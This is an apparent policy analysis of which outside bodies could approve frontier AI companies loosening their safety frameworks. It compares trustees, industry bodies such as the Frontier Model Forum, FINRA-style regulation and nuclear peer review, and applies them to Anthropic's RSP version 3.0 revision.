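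Trustees would still not be democratic. They would be imposing their judgement on a matter that voters might decide differently, and a legislature could rightly replace them. While they serve, they should explain their decisions by publishing the reasons for every consent and refusal, including dissents, and by holding a yearly public meeting where critics can question them.

### Verdict on the four tests

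**Independence.** A trust with its own endowment and an entrenched special share could pass this test more comfortably than any private auditor or insurer now does, because it could refuse consent without losing income or office. The LTBT comes fairly close, but it fails for a consent role because the founders and employees may be able to overrule it and because its existing rights over Risk Reports come from a policy the board can rewrite. The OpenAI Foundation clearly fails, since it shares directors with the business and owns a large part of it.

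**Expertise.** Trustees don't meet this criterion on their own, but they can with permanent staff, money for outside tests and guaranteed access. The LTBT's power to approve reviewers is a start, but those reviewers study Risk Reports rather than proposed amendments.

Civil-society trustees face very little liability, and under Anthropic's arrangement the right to sue belongs to the wrong people. An independent enforcer would help more than exposing trustees to large damages, which would mostly discourage good candidates from serving.

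**Capture risk** is moderate. Trustees don't need repeat business, but they may come to equate the public's interest with the company's survival, as Reuters' trustees arguably did. Warning signs would include trustees leaving for jobs at the company or reversing a refusal without new evidence.

Anthropic could quickly give the LTBT a veto by replacing "in consultation with" in its policy with words that require agreement. The board could reverse the change just as quickly after consulting the trust, unless the veto also covered changes to that clause. To give the trustees a veto that the board couldn't withdraw by itself, Anthropic would have to put it in the company's charter, which would take longer and need the founders' votes.

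## Industry bodies

The people who could best spot a weak argument for loosening a framework often work for the company's rivals. They have built similar models and run similar tests, and some have probably wanted to drop the same commitment. An industry body could use that knowledge, because its members are the AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum is one such body, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning another, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

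### The Frontier Model Forum

The Forum launched in July 2023. In testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026, its executive director, Meserole (2026), named six member companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceX and Nvidia, which later signed the White House accord, were not among them.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, members fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees Meserole. The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the American tax category for business associations, though it says it does not lobby. Its three tasks are to identify good safety practices, advance the science behind them and help companies share information. An earlier version of *Our mission* also promised a global advisory board of leaders from across the field, but the current version doesn't mention one.

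None of these tasks gives the Forum power over a member's safety framework, but it does set conditions for joining. In 2024, the criteria in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* required a company to publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, show that its safety reviews could delay a release, and commit to at least three years of funding. They set no minimum standard for the guidelines and no penalty for weakening them later, so a member could raise its biological-weapons threshold and still meet every condition.

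The Frontier Model Forum has more influence through its publications. Its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* lists papers on what a framework should contain, how to test models and how to set thresholds. In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Forum discusses two ways to decide how much risk is acceptable, but doesn't choose between them. A company can compare its model with a fixed historical level of risk, or ask how much the model adds to existing risk. The paper warns that the first method could handicap a developer whose rivals use weaker safeguards, and that the second could allow "risk creep".

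That is a fair account of the problem, and OpenAI's competitor clause is an example of the second method. But every Forum member would gain some freedom if the industry settled on a baseline that rises with rivals' risks, so the Forum is poorly suited to making the choice, though it is a good place to explain it.

The Forum's clearest achievement is getting rivals to share information about dangers. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* mentions a year of work with the members' experts and lawyers to define what they could share. Members have since exchanged material including collections of jailbreaks, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes plans to include other developers.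 But in May 2026 the Forum was still asking for clearer rules and protections for companies that share information (Frontier Model Forum, 2026).

A request to loosen a framework would be harder to share than a jailbreak, because rivals might learn from it when the company planned to launch a model, which tests the model had failed and how far ahead the company was. The company would therefore have good reason to hide the evidence that a consenting party needs.

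### The planned Standards Authority

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body for frontier AI, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a body that would get its funding from AI companies, vet models before release, and be able to coordinate a slowdown across the industry.

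According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later required to release a model in the United States. Hassabis argued that industry would have to provide most of the money, because the body would need excellent staff and a great deal of computing power.

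OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea of an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks began before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They had first wanted a federal supervisor, but the executive order that might have provided one stalled.

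Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, lists three proposed tasks:

- setting standards for testing models before release
- setting standards for reporting safety incidents
- certifying outside auditors.

Nobody has explained how the Authority would enforce its standards, and its listed functions do not include approving changes to members' frameworks. Common testing standards could still help whoever approves those changes by giving them something to compare a company's request with, which they lack today.

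Other developers have objected. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but asks who gets to write them. His question is reasonable even though he runs a smaller competitor, because a testing standard that cost $50 million to meet would be much harder for Cohere to meet than for Google.

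If Meta stays out, each founder could ask the Authority to let it loosen its framework, arguing that it can't afford a safeguard that Meta doesn't use. The Authority would have no power over Meta.

The companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and they do not appear to have announced a launch by early December. Stan reported that the founders have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, so they may choose their auditors before the Authority starts certifying any.

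### Why rivals could be too lenient or too strict

Suppose company A asks an industry committee for permission to drop a safeguard, and its rival, company B, has a vote. If B cares only about its own interests, it will vote yes when

*G* > *L* + *p* × *R*.

Here *G* is what B gains if the decision makes it easier for B to drop its own safeguard later, and *L* is the business B loses because A can now launch sooner. *p* is the chance that the change leads to a disaster, and *R* is the harm such a disaster would do to B through lost public trust and new regulation.

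In a hypothetical case, dropping the safeguard would save B $50 million and A's earlier launch would cost B $30 million, leaving B a net gain of $20 million. A disaster would cost B $5 billion and society $100 billion, so B will vote yes as long as *p* is below 0.4%. At 0.3%, the expected harm to society is $300 million, but B's share is only $15 million, so B approves the change to get the same freedom for itself.

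Now suppose B sells a different kind of product and never needed the safeguard. It gains nothing from the precedent, so *G* is zero, and it will vote no even if the change is perfectly safe, just to delay A's launch by another few months.

The same committee can have both biases, and they don't cancel out, because its decision depends on how many members want the same change that year, which has little to do with whether the change is dangerous. OpenAI's competitor clause would add to the first bias. If OpenAI voted to let a rival release a highly capable model with weaker safeguards, it could later cite that model as a reason to weaken its own safeguards.

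The second bias has a well-documented precedent in building standards. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many American governments adopt as law, was due to vote on allowing plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and attend the meeting. The proposal lost by 394 to 390. The steel makers said they were worried about toxic fumes, and some may have been, but they had paid people who knew little about the subject to attend. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the law protecting lobbying did not shield the main organiser from a competition claim.

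The obvious remedy is to bar companies from voting on their rivals' requests. In a body with three members, that would exclude both of the requester's rivals and leave nobody to decide, so people from outside the industry would have to vote instead.

### What FINRA has that the planned Authority lacks

FINRA oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms and depends on their fees and fines. Its bylaws require public governors to outnumber industry governors on its board and reserve some industry seats for small firms so that the largest can't take them all. Nearly every firm that deals in securities with the American public has to belong, so a broker that dislikes a decision can't leave without giving up that business.

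FINRA also has a rule, Rule 1017, that closely resembles the consent requirement proposed for AI. When a brokerage joins FINRA, it signs an agreement that may restrict its business, for example by barring it from holding customers' money. Under the rule, the firm must apply for approval before it removes or changes such a restriction. FINRA employees make the first decision, without a vote by rival brokers. The firm can appeal to a council inside FINRA and then to the SEC, the federal agency that supervises FINRA.

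FINRA in turn needs permission to change its own rules. Section 19(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 sets out the procedure:

1. FINRA files the proposed rule with the SEC and explains its purpose and its effect on competition.
2. The SEC publishes the proposal and invites comments.
3. Within 45 days, or 90 if it extends the deadline, the SEC approves the rule, rejects it or opens a fuller review. The longest reviews can take 240 days from publication.
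4. The SEC must approve the rule if it is consistent with the Act, and must otherwise reject it.

The requirement covers stricter rules as well as looser ones. Fees and some administrative changes can take effect on filing, although the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. Since 2010, a proposed rule has counted as approved if the SEC misses its final deadline. An AI version of the procedure should not copy this feature, because a small authority facing several requests at once could approve a dangerous change by falling behind.

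FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, failed badly even though the SEC oversaw it. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that Nasdaq dealers rarely quoted many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. In 1996 the SEC criticised the NASD for failing to police the dealers and for letting them have too much influence over it. The NASD had to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its board. The public majority on FINRA's board, which people now admire, came partly from that scandal.

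As reported, the AI companies' plan would copy FINRA's funding model but not its supervision by the SEC. Without a supervisor like the SEC, the companies could change the Authority's rules as easily as they now change their own frameworks. A company that couldn't get consent to lower a threshold could ask the other members to lower the common standard.

### Five unresolved design questions

In the July 2026 Council on Foreign Relations article, three specialists, two of them former senior AI officials in government, set out the main problems with a FINRA-style body. They were writing about a body that tests models, but each problem also applies to one that approves framework changes.

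| Question | The problem | What it would mean for consent |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Industry money creates conflicts, and public governors can acquire conflicts of their own, which the article calls "composition drift" | Governors should have to disclose new ties to AI companies throughout their terms |
| National security | A body with early access to every frontier model would attract spies, and some of its findings would be state secrets | It couldn't publish all its reasons, so someone with a security clearance would have to review them |
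| Legitimacy | Foreign governments may not accept an American body that industry pays for | Its consent might not satisfy the EU's AI Office |
| Access and talent | Companies decide what evaluators can see, and most of the experts work in industry | If a company withholds evidence, its request should fail |
| Measurement | Models change between tests, and results often lack any statement of uncertainty | Consent should lapse when the model changes substantially |

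The article's first recommendation is to separate three jobs: writing safety specifications, building shared testing equipment and evaluating models. AI companies could help pay for the equipment, but they should not fund decisions about what counts as safe. Consenting to a looser framework is mostly the first job, because the body has to decide whether a standard should change. By this principle, AI companies should not fund the people who decide on consent.

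This can be reconciled with Hassabis's view that industry must provide most of the funding, because large-scale testing costs much more than a small decision panel. Companies could pay for computers and test software through a common fund, while a government grant or a foundation with no ties to AI companies could pay the panel.

### The nuclear industry's peer reviewers

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 damaged the reputation of every American utility with a reactor. That December the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Its teams, which include engineers on loan from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and score it from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps its reports confidential but reveals the scores at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, so those whose plants did badly have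 their scores revealed in front of peers whose opinion matters to them.

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) explains why utilities accepted this. They believed that another serious accident at any plant could shut down the whole industry, so a weak operator put all of them at risk.

Peer pressure had far more force at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania once the regulator had shut the plant. INPO had criticised its management for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that control-room operators were sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner, Philadelphia Electric, a letter that called the operators' conduct an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

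The voting formula helps explain INPO's success. The harm a utility would suffer from another's disaster, *R*, was enormous. The competitive loss, *L*, was close to zero because most utilities had local monopolies, so a utility in Georgia gained no customers when one in Pennsylvania got a bad score. *G* was also limited, because utilities had to meet the NRC's standards even if their peers were lenient.

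A shared reputation is not enough by itself to make self-regulation work. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. They too feared that the public would blame all of them for one company's accident. But at first the programme had no serious penalties and no compulsory outside checks. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical firms and found that the members improved no faster, and possibly more slowly.

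Frontier AI companies have some of this shared fear. When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis all supported the idea. But AI companies compete for the same customers, so one company's accident might bring its rivals business as well as public anger. They also have no equivalent of the NRC. The AI industry now looks more like the chemical companies than the utilities, though that could change if a disaster led governments to threaten the whole industry.

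INPO is an imperfect model for consent. It judges how well people run a plant, while the NRC decides whether the operator may weaken its safety programmes. INPO can also miss problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining. Neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC's inspectors had caught it in time. INPO also gets candour partly by promising secrecy, whereas a body that lets an AI company drop a public promise should explain why in public.

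### Competition law

Rival companies that meet to decide what one of them may do risk breaking competition law, whichever way they decide. In the United States, private claimants who win such a case can collect three times their losses.

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) concerned a safety device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low. Hydrolevel's version had a time delay. An executive at the dominant manufacturer, McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the engineering society's boiler code. He helped draft a question to the society about such delays, and the committee's chairman wrote an answer suggesting that they were unsafe. The society sent the answer on its letterhead, and McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device.

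The Supreme Court held the society liable because the volunteers had appeared to act with its authority, even though it had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. An industry body could face the same liability if a researcher on loan from one AI company drafted the reasons for refusing another company's request.

An industry body can also get into legal trouble by being too lenient. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the country's four main carmakers and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 they had used a joint research programme to delay pollution controls, partly by agreeing that none would install a device before a set date. The companies settled that autumn without admitting guilt, and the court's decree banned such agreements. If AI companies on a committee all let one another test half as often, a prosecutor could see that as a similar agreement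 not to compete on safety.

Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, which it called a question for Congress. Courts usually judge genuine product standards less harshly. But Hassabis wants the new body to be able to coordinate an industry slowdown, and an agreement to slow down could look like an agreement to restrict output.

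Under a 2004 statute, a standards organisation that notifies the authorities is liable only for a successful claimant's actual losses, instead of three times as much. To qualify, the organisation must have open procedures, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. A group of three companies would struggle to meet those conditions. The statute also doesn't protect the companies that take part.

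Real government supervision would protect the body better. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), a state board of mostly practising dentists had told other businesses to stop whitening teeth. The board claimed the state's immunity from federal competition law, but the Supreme Court held that a board controlled by people who work in the market it regulates has that immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must be able to review and reverse particular decisions, so a yearly report to a ministry would probably not be enough.

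Supervision would matter even more if Congress made membership compulsory. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body may not exercise government power unsupervised. A compulsory AI authority would therefore need a statute that gives it the power to decide requests, lets a public agency overrule each decision, and grants immunity for decisions made in good faith. FINRA has broad immunity when it acts as a regulator. An AI body's immunity should not cover anyone who hides a conflict of interest or passes a company's secrets to a rival.

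### How industry bodies do on the four tests

The Frontier Model Forum fails the independence test. A company that asked the Forum for consent would have a representative on its board and could threaten to stop paying fees. The planned Standards Authority would fail too if its founders choose its leaders and can leave whenever they like. A body like FINRA could pass, but only with compulsory fees, a board majority of public members whom the companies don't choose, and a government supervisor.

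The strongest argument for an industry body is expertise, because its members employ many of the people who best understand frontier models. But if employees of rival companies judged a request, they would see a competitor's plans. The body would therefore need its own permanent staff, many of whom could be former industry researchers. Until the Forum has such staff, its knowledge is more useful for writing general guidance than for deciding individual cases.

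Liability pushes an industry body towards giving consent. Suppose a bad consent would cost it $100 million, wrongly refusing a safe change would cost it $10 million, and refusing would lose it no fees. By the earlier formula, it would consent to any change with less than about a 9% chance of serious harm. Competition law can triple the cost of a wrongful refusal, which would raise the cut-off to 23%. Victims of a bad consent have less law to rely on, although they sometimes win. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), New Jersey's highest court upheld a verdict against a trade association that had not recommended a screening test before a patient caught HIV from a transfusion. Immunity for good-faith refusals would remove much of the imbalance.

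The Forum has a higher risk of capture than any other candidate because its members already control it, so its decisions would favour them from the start. The risk would be moderate in a supervised body with a majority of public governors. The warning signs there would be public governors taking consulting work from AI companies, or repeated approval of changes that every member wanted.

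## The candidates tested on one real revision

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, its largest revision so far. The company dropped its promise to pause if safeguards were not ready and committed to new reporting on risk. No outside party had to agree. If consent had been required, the outside party would have needed to compare the two versions, hear from the company and its critics, and decide whether to approve the change.

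### The two texts compared

In version 2.2, Anthropic set out the steps it would take if a model needed ASL-3 protections that weren't ready. It would first try temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an isolated network. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from customers or delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

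Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, so by 2026 the promise mattered mainly for the next level, ASL-4, which the company had never fully defined. The table shows the main changes in version 3.0 and how the sorting procedure classifies them.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Withdraw the model, delete its weights or pause training if temporary measures fail | Delay only in two situations that depend on rivals, and only for models that greatly speed up AI research | Looser |
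| Protection against theft by states | Required at the higher AI-research threshold, expected at the higher weapons threshold | A recommendation to the whole industry | Looser |
| Models that could replace a junior AI researcher | Anthropic must make a written case that it has reduced the risk of misaligned behaviour to an acceptable level | Threshold removed | Looser |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Not covered | Looser |
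| Cyberattacks | On a list of abilities to keep investigating | List removed | Looser |
| Telling the US government | Promised when a model needs more than baseline protection | No such promise | Looser |
| Risk Reports | None | Every three to six months, covering some internal models too | Tighter |
| Roadmap | None | Public safety goals, which are not hard commitments | Tighter |
| Outside review | A yearly check that Anthropic followed its procedures | The same check, plus a review of the substance in narrow circumstances | Tighter |

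The pause is harder to classify than it looks in the table, because version 2.2 already had an escape clause. In a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic still gained freedom in two ways. Under the old footnote, it could relax only if a rival was at or near the threshold. Under version 3.0, it has to delay only if it has "clear evidence" that no rival will get there soon, or strong evidence that all the relevant rivals are being careful. So Anthropic no longer has to wait when nobody knows how far along its rivals are. The new promises to delay also apply only to models that could dramatically accelerate research, which for now means AI research. A model that could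 help a team of experts design a new pathogen doesn't trigger them. In the current version, Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but an outsider could not hold it to that.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong protections and lower them if rivals were careless, but it now starts from weaker ones and raises them if rivals are careful or it has a clear lead. They stress that the company kept all its existing protections, so the loosening affects future models.

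Some smaller changes are easy to miss. Anthropic used to promise to publish a new version before it took effect, and now promises to publish it on or before the day it takes effect. The sorter would have to mark this change as looser, although an outside party would probably agree to it quickly.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) made much the same comparison for the whole document, tracing 69 commitments from version 2.2 and finding 86 material changes. Anthropic had weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments, strengthened 4 and added 26. An outside party would therefore have received up to 56 requests for consent, and fewer if the relocated commitments were just as binding in their new documents.

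Zhu also compared the 86 changes with Anthropic's own account of the revision. The company clearly announced 28, pointed vaguely to 31 and did not identify 27, including the removal of the list that had covered cyberattacks. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison for its other revisions since May 2025, but not for this one.

These counts involve a lot of judgement. Claude models, which Anthropic makes, did the first coding, and Zhu settled the disputed cases. No second person coded independently. When other Claude models recoded a sample, they disagreed with Zhu mostly about whether Anthropic had announced a change clearly or vaguely, so the figure of 56 is more reliable than the split between 28 and 31.

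### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring the policy. The first was that its tests no longer gave clear results. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also produced ambiguous results, and by the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available.

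Anthropic also said that governments had moved towards competitiveness and growth, so it could not count on regulation to make rivals adopt the same protections. Finally, it said that a single company might be unable to provide the protections needed at higher levels, and cited the research organisation RAND, which describes its strictest security standard, Level 5, as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit.

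All three reasons rest on Anthropic's familiar argument against stopping alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

The security argument has a gap because RAND's remark is about Level 5, while the protection Anthropic turned into an industry recommendation is roughly Level 4. The old policy warned that the highest research threshold might need more than ASL-4, but a competent outside party would still have asked for separate evidence that Level 4 was out of reach.

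Williams and Freund also relay an argument about incentives. Under the old policy, a company had a reason not to admit that its model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would bring enormous costs or even a pause. This is a serious problem, since penalising honest measurement can lead companies to hide the danger the rule is supposed to reveal. But Anthropic could also have addressed this by letting someone else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

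### The charge of a broken promise

Many of the critics accept that the old policy had become unworkable but object that Anthropic had let people rely on it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) makes this case at length and says that almost nobody wants the company to keep a bad promise purely because it made one. He argues that being right to break a promise doesn't undo the harm of breaking it, and that Anthropic's next commitments deserve less trust.

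The evidence for the charge is mostly what employees said. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic staff telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher there, once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". After the revision, Hubinger replied that the remark was about where the lines were and was not a promise that they would never move. Another employee, Drake Thomas, prefers version 3.0 but conceded that the early text and many staff statements had made the commitments look much more ironclad than they turned out to be, which Thomas called poor judgement.

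In Anthropic's defence, every version of the policy could be amended, and the escape clause was in the footnotes. Williams and Freund already doubted that the company would ever pause, so the loss of the promise troubled them less than it did others. But they say Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the promise was binding. That seems fair, because although the company followed its own amendment rule, it had benefited from people's belief that the promise was firmer than the rule made it.

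Williams and Freund started out rather negative about version 3.0 and became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options:

1. It could keep the promise and actually pause, and so fall behind.
2. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't.
3. It could drop the promise openly and add other measures.

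They prefer the last, partly because no other frontier company explains its decisions to go ahead with a model in such a structured way. They still worry that rivals will copy the loosening but not the reports, and that Anthropic assesses its own work. They also think Anthropic could have offered more, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or a board vote before releasing models above a certain capability.

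Their list omits a fourth option, in which Anthropic would have kept the promise but let an outside party waive it. The company would then have had to persuade that party that its contribution to the risk was small, which would have reduced the temptation in the second option. It would still have fallen behind if the outside party wrongly refused, so the option's value depends on who holds the power to waive.

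Anthropic can also change the additions later, as it changed the pause. Version 3.0 promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance, and Anthropic described those readers as a check on excessive redaction. In July 2026 it reduced the requirement to at least 200 employees, citing its own growth and the sensitivity of some information. That may be sensible, but an outside party that had accepted the reports in exchange for giving up the pause would have wanted a say.

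Anthropic could have given an outside party 60 days to decide whether to consent without delaying the release. According to Thomas, staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025 and saw drafts close to the final text at least three months before it was released.

### How each candidate might have decided

Nobody asked these bodies for consent, so the judgements below are inferred from what they knew and what they had to gain or lose in February 2026. No candidate was well placed to answer all three questions raised by the request to drop the pause: a technical one (could Anthropic reach Level 4 security in time?), a strategic one (would the world be safer if it stopped while others continued?) and one of fairness (what did it owe to people who had relied on the promise?).

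**Government bodies** could have judged the technical question best. RAND says that Level 5 would probably require help from the national security community, so a public institute might have asked its government for that help before accepting that the standard was impossible. None of these bodies stood to lose much in court. CAISI had a political reason to consent, since the administration wanted American companies to move fast, though a personal or political quarrel with Anthropic could have led it to refuse. The British institute would have risked losing its voluntary access if it refused. The EU's AI Office had the least reason to please the company, but its enforcement powers would not start for another five months and it had little experience of judging such arguments.

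METR came closest to giving a real answer. Its representative Chris Painter welcomed the emphasis on transparent risk reporting but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment causes alarm. METR could have judged whether the tests were really as ambiguous as Anthropic said. It stood to lose access to unreleased models, and it had introduced the idea of responsible scaling policies, which might have made it protective of thresholds. But version 3.0 created a new role for outside reviewers, for which METR was an obvious candidate. A general audit firm could have confirmed that the existing ASL-3 protections were still running, but it would probably have declined to say whether Anthropic should drop the pause.

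**An insurer** might have approved of dropping the promise to pause, which critics disliked, because victims' lawyers could have cited that promise. It might have objected to the Risk Reports, which critics praised, because a report in which Anthropic admits that a model poses a significant risk could give those lawyers new evidence. The extra danger of a catastrophe would hardly have affected an insurer whose policy covered so little of the loss.

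**Anthropic's trustees** had the right background for the strategic and fairness questions and no financial stake. But like Reuters' trustees, they would have found it hard to reject an argument about the company's survival. Version 3.0 also gave the trust a new power to approve some Risk Reports. The company did not say in its announcement what the trust had advised. Trustees with a narrower duty might well have insisted on keeping some form of pause.

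**An industry body** would have understood the request very well but had the worst reasons for either agreeing or refusing. Agreeing would have given OpenAI and Google an excuse to weaken their own commitments, which is what Williams and Freund fear. Refusing would have won them little business, because no pause was imminent in February.

Most of these interests give the candidates a reason to consent. The revision also offered evaluators and trustees something they might want, which can sway them even if the company doesn't intend it to. A body with a veto should therefore recuse itself from any decision that would give it new work or powers.

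### The four-test verdicts

The two bodies marked with an asterisk do not exist yet.

| Candidate | Independence | Expertise | Liability for a bad consent | Capture risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Close to a pass | Unproven, but it can hire | Almost none | Moderate |
| UK AI Security Institute | Secure funding, voluntary access | Pass | Almost none | Moderate |
| CAISI | Fail | Capable but too small | Almost none | High |
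| Specialist evaluators | Fail under present contracts | Pass for some dangers | Low | High |
| General audit firms | Mixed | Pass on controls and records only | Higher, but often capped | High |
| Commercial insurers | Weaker than it looks | Fail | Certain, but small beside a catastrophe | High |
| LTBT | Fail for this role | Fail without technical staff | Very low | Moderate |
| Endowed trust with its own staff* | Pass | Pass, if access is guaranteed | Very low | Moderate |
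| Frontier Model Forum | Fail | Strong, but held by rivals' employees | Favours consent | Very high |
| Supervised industry body* | Pass, if the public majority is real | Pass with its own staff | A statute could set it | Moderate |

No existing body clearly passes on both independence and expertise. Possible responses are to build a better body or to require two existing ones to agree.

### What a second signature is worth

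*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) describes how launch controllers ask every station in turn before a rocket takes off, and a single "no-go" holds the launch. A consent rule could work the same way with two outside parties, either of which could block a change. The company would then get fewer harmful changes through, but also fewer harmless ones. A small model shows when this trade-off is worthwhile.

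Let *p* be the share of proposed changes that are harmful, *a* the chance that a body approves a harmful one, and *r* the chance that it refuses a harmless one. *H* is the cost of approving a harmful change, and *D* is the cost of refusing a harmless one. Then

expected loss per proposal = *p* × *a* × *H* + (1 − *p*) × *r* × *D*.

All the inputs are invented. Suppose three in ten proposals are harmful, *H* is 10 and *D* is 1. An auditor approves 40% of harmful changes and refuses 10% of harmless ones. A body of trustees is more suspicious and less expert, so it approves 30% of harmful changes and refuses 30% of harmless ones.

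- With the auditor alone, the loss is 0.3 × 0.4 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 1 = 1.27.
- With the trustees alone, it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 1 = 1.11.

Now suppose the company needs both bodies to consent, and their mistakes are independent. Both approve a harmful change 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of the time. Harmless changes also need both approvals, so the pair refuses 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 37% of them. The loss falls to about 0.62, roughly half the loss with either body alone.

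If the trustees' and the auditor's mistakes fully overlap, the pair is no better than the trustees alone. Every harmful change that fools the trustees also fools the auditor, and the trustees already refuse every harmless change that the auditor would refuse. The loss is again 1.11, and the auditor's fee is an added expense.

If the auditor and the trustees make mistakes independently, requiring the trustees' consent as well as the auditor's reduces expected harm from harmful approvals by 0.3 × 0.28 × *H* and increases expected losses from extra refusals by 0.7 × 0.27 × *D*. The benefit is larger when *H* is more than about 2.25 times *D*. A change to a weapons threshold would surely meet that condition, but a change to a report's publication date might not, so one signature should be enough for minor loosening.

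In this model, a rule that banned all loosening would have a loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.70, lower than the loss for the auditor or the trustees alone. With these inputs, a mediocre outside party is worse than a frozen text, and even the pair is only slightly better. If the pair's mistakes overlapped half the time, its loss would be about 0.86 and the ban would be better.

The ban looks good partly because many of the proposals are harmful. Companies that expect a refusal may stop submitting their worst ideas, so it is worth changing *p* while holding everything else fixed.

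| Who decides | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company alone, which approves everything | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Nobody, because all loosening is banned | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Auditor | 1.27 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Trustees | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Both, with independent mistakes | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Both, with fully overlapping mistakes | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.44 |

When one proposal in ten is harmful, the ban becomes much worse than any outside party, and the pair is only slightly better than the auditor. When fewer than about 9% are harmful, the auditor does better alone, because the trustees mostly block harmless changes. But the second signature may itself deter harmful proposals, so they could return if a company, as it might, cites this result to drop the signature after a few years with few of them.

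A company should not be able to choose which of two bodies consents. If it needed only one of them to agree, it could take each request to whichever one it had fooled, and the loss at *p* = 0.3 would rise to about 1.76, higher than with either body alone.

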